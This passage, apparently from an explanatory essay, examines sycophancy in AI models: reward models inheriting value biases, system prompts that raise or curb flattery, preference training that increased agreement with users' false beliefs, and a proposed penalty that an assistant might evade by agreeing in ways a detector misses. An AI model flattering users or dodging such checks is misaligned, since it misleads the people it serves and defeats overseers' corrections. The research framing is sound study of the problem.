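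The polite-speech model doesn't penalise falsehood in itself, so its weight for informing isn't quite a measure of truthfulness. The stories also told the AI models what the speaker really thought, so the results concern willingness to share an unwelcome opinion, not the ability to recognise a mistake.

The reward model may add biases of its own, because developers usually build it from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from the Llama and Gemma families and found that they gave higher scores to different values. The researchers traced these differences to the original language models. The differences remained when they trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Two developers could therefore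 use the same labels and still reward somewhat different answers.

### System prompts

Developers can change a trained assistant's behaviour with a system prompt, which is instructions that the assistant receives before the user's message. OpenAI used one to reduce the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update on the Sunday after its release, before restoring the older version. This change did not alter the labels or the training.

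System prompts can also make a model more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their paper, by using a system prompt to tell two models to be warm instead of training them to be. This affected accuracy less than training did, and less consistently, but when the user stated a false belief, error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other.

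When Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make the listener feel good rather than inform her, the models gave less weight to informing and more to how they appeared. Similar instructions affected people much less in the original study of polite speech. A test of a commercial assistant therefore measures the effects of its system prompt as well as its training, and the tester may not know what the prompt contains.

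### Training that makes models more truthful

The results above suggest that Kazeev and Phan go too far in claiming that any progress developers have made on honesty has come in spite of people's preferences. On most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored corrections higher on average than replies that agreed with the user's mistake, and choosing the highest-scoring reply made such agreement less likely. If those reward models even roughly reflected the labels they were trained on, the labels favoured truth more often than flattery.

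However, this didn't guarantee a more truthful model overall. In the same study, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after preference training than before it. A reward that favours the truth on most questions can still increase sycophancy overall if it increases agreement a lot on some questions and reduces it only slightly on the rest. The reduction can be small if, for instance, the starting model already corrects nearly everyone on those questions.

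Other rewards that improved truthfulness relied less on ordinary human preferences. Wen's models became more accurate when rewarded for correct answers, and Murthy's gave more weight to informing after training on AI judgements meant to favour truthfulness. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what makes up its primary reward signal, which restrained sycophancy, so we can't credit raters with that effect.

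Developers can also correct the reward without changing the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest amount that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the two-reply version of the teacher's case, this amount is 0.3, which cancels the falsehood's advantage, so training leaves the odds unchanged. They haven't tested this minimal correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer would need to detect reliably when a user was wrong and the reply agreed, and the assistant might learn to agree in ways the detector missed.

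If a developer used such a correction, an assistant could be truthful even though its training labels favoured flattery. To learn about the raters from the assistant, researchers would have to train several copies of one starting model with the same penalty and no system prompt, changing only the labels. One copy could learn from raters who judged the facts for themselves, and another from raters who saw the relevant facts before choosing between the same answers. If only the first copy became more likely to tell the teacher that she was right about the Great Wall, the cause would be errors that raters had missed. If both did, the cause would more likely be the informed raters' own preferences, but researchers would need a third copy, trained on randomly assigned labels, to rule out an effect of the training itself.
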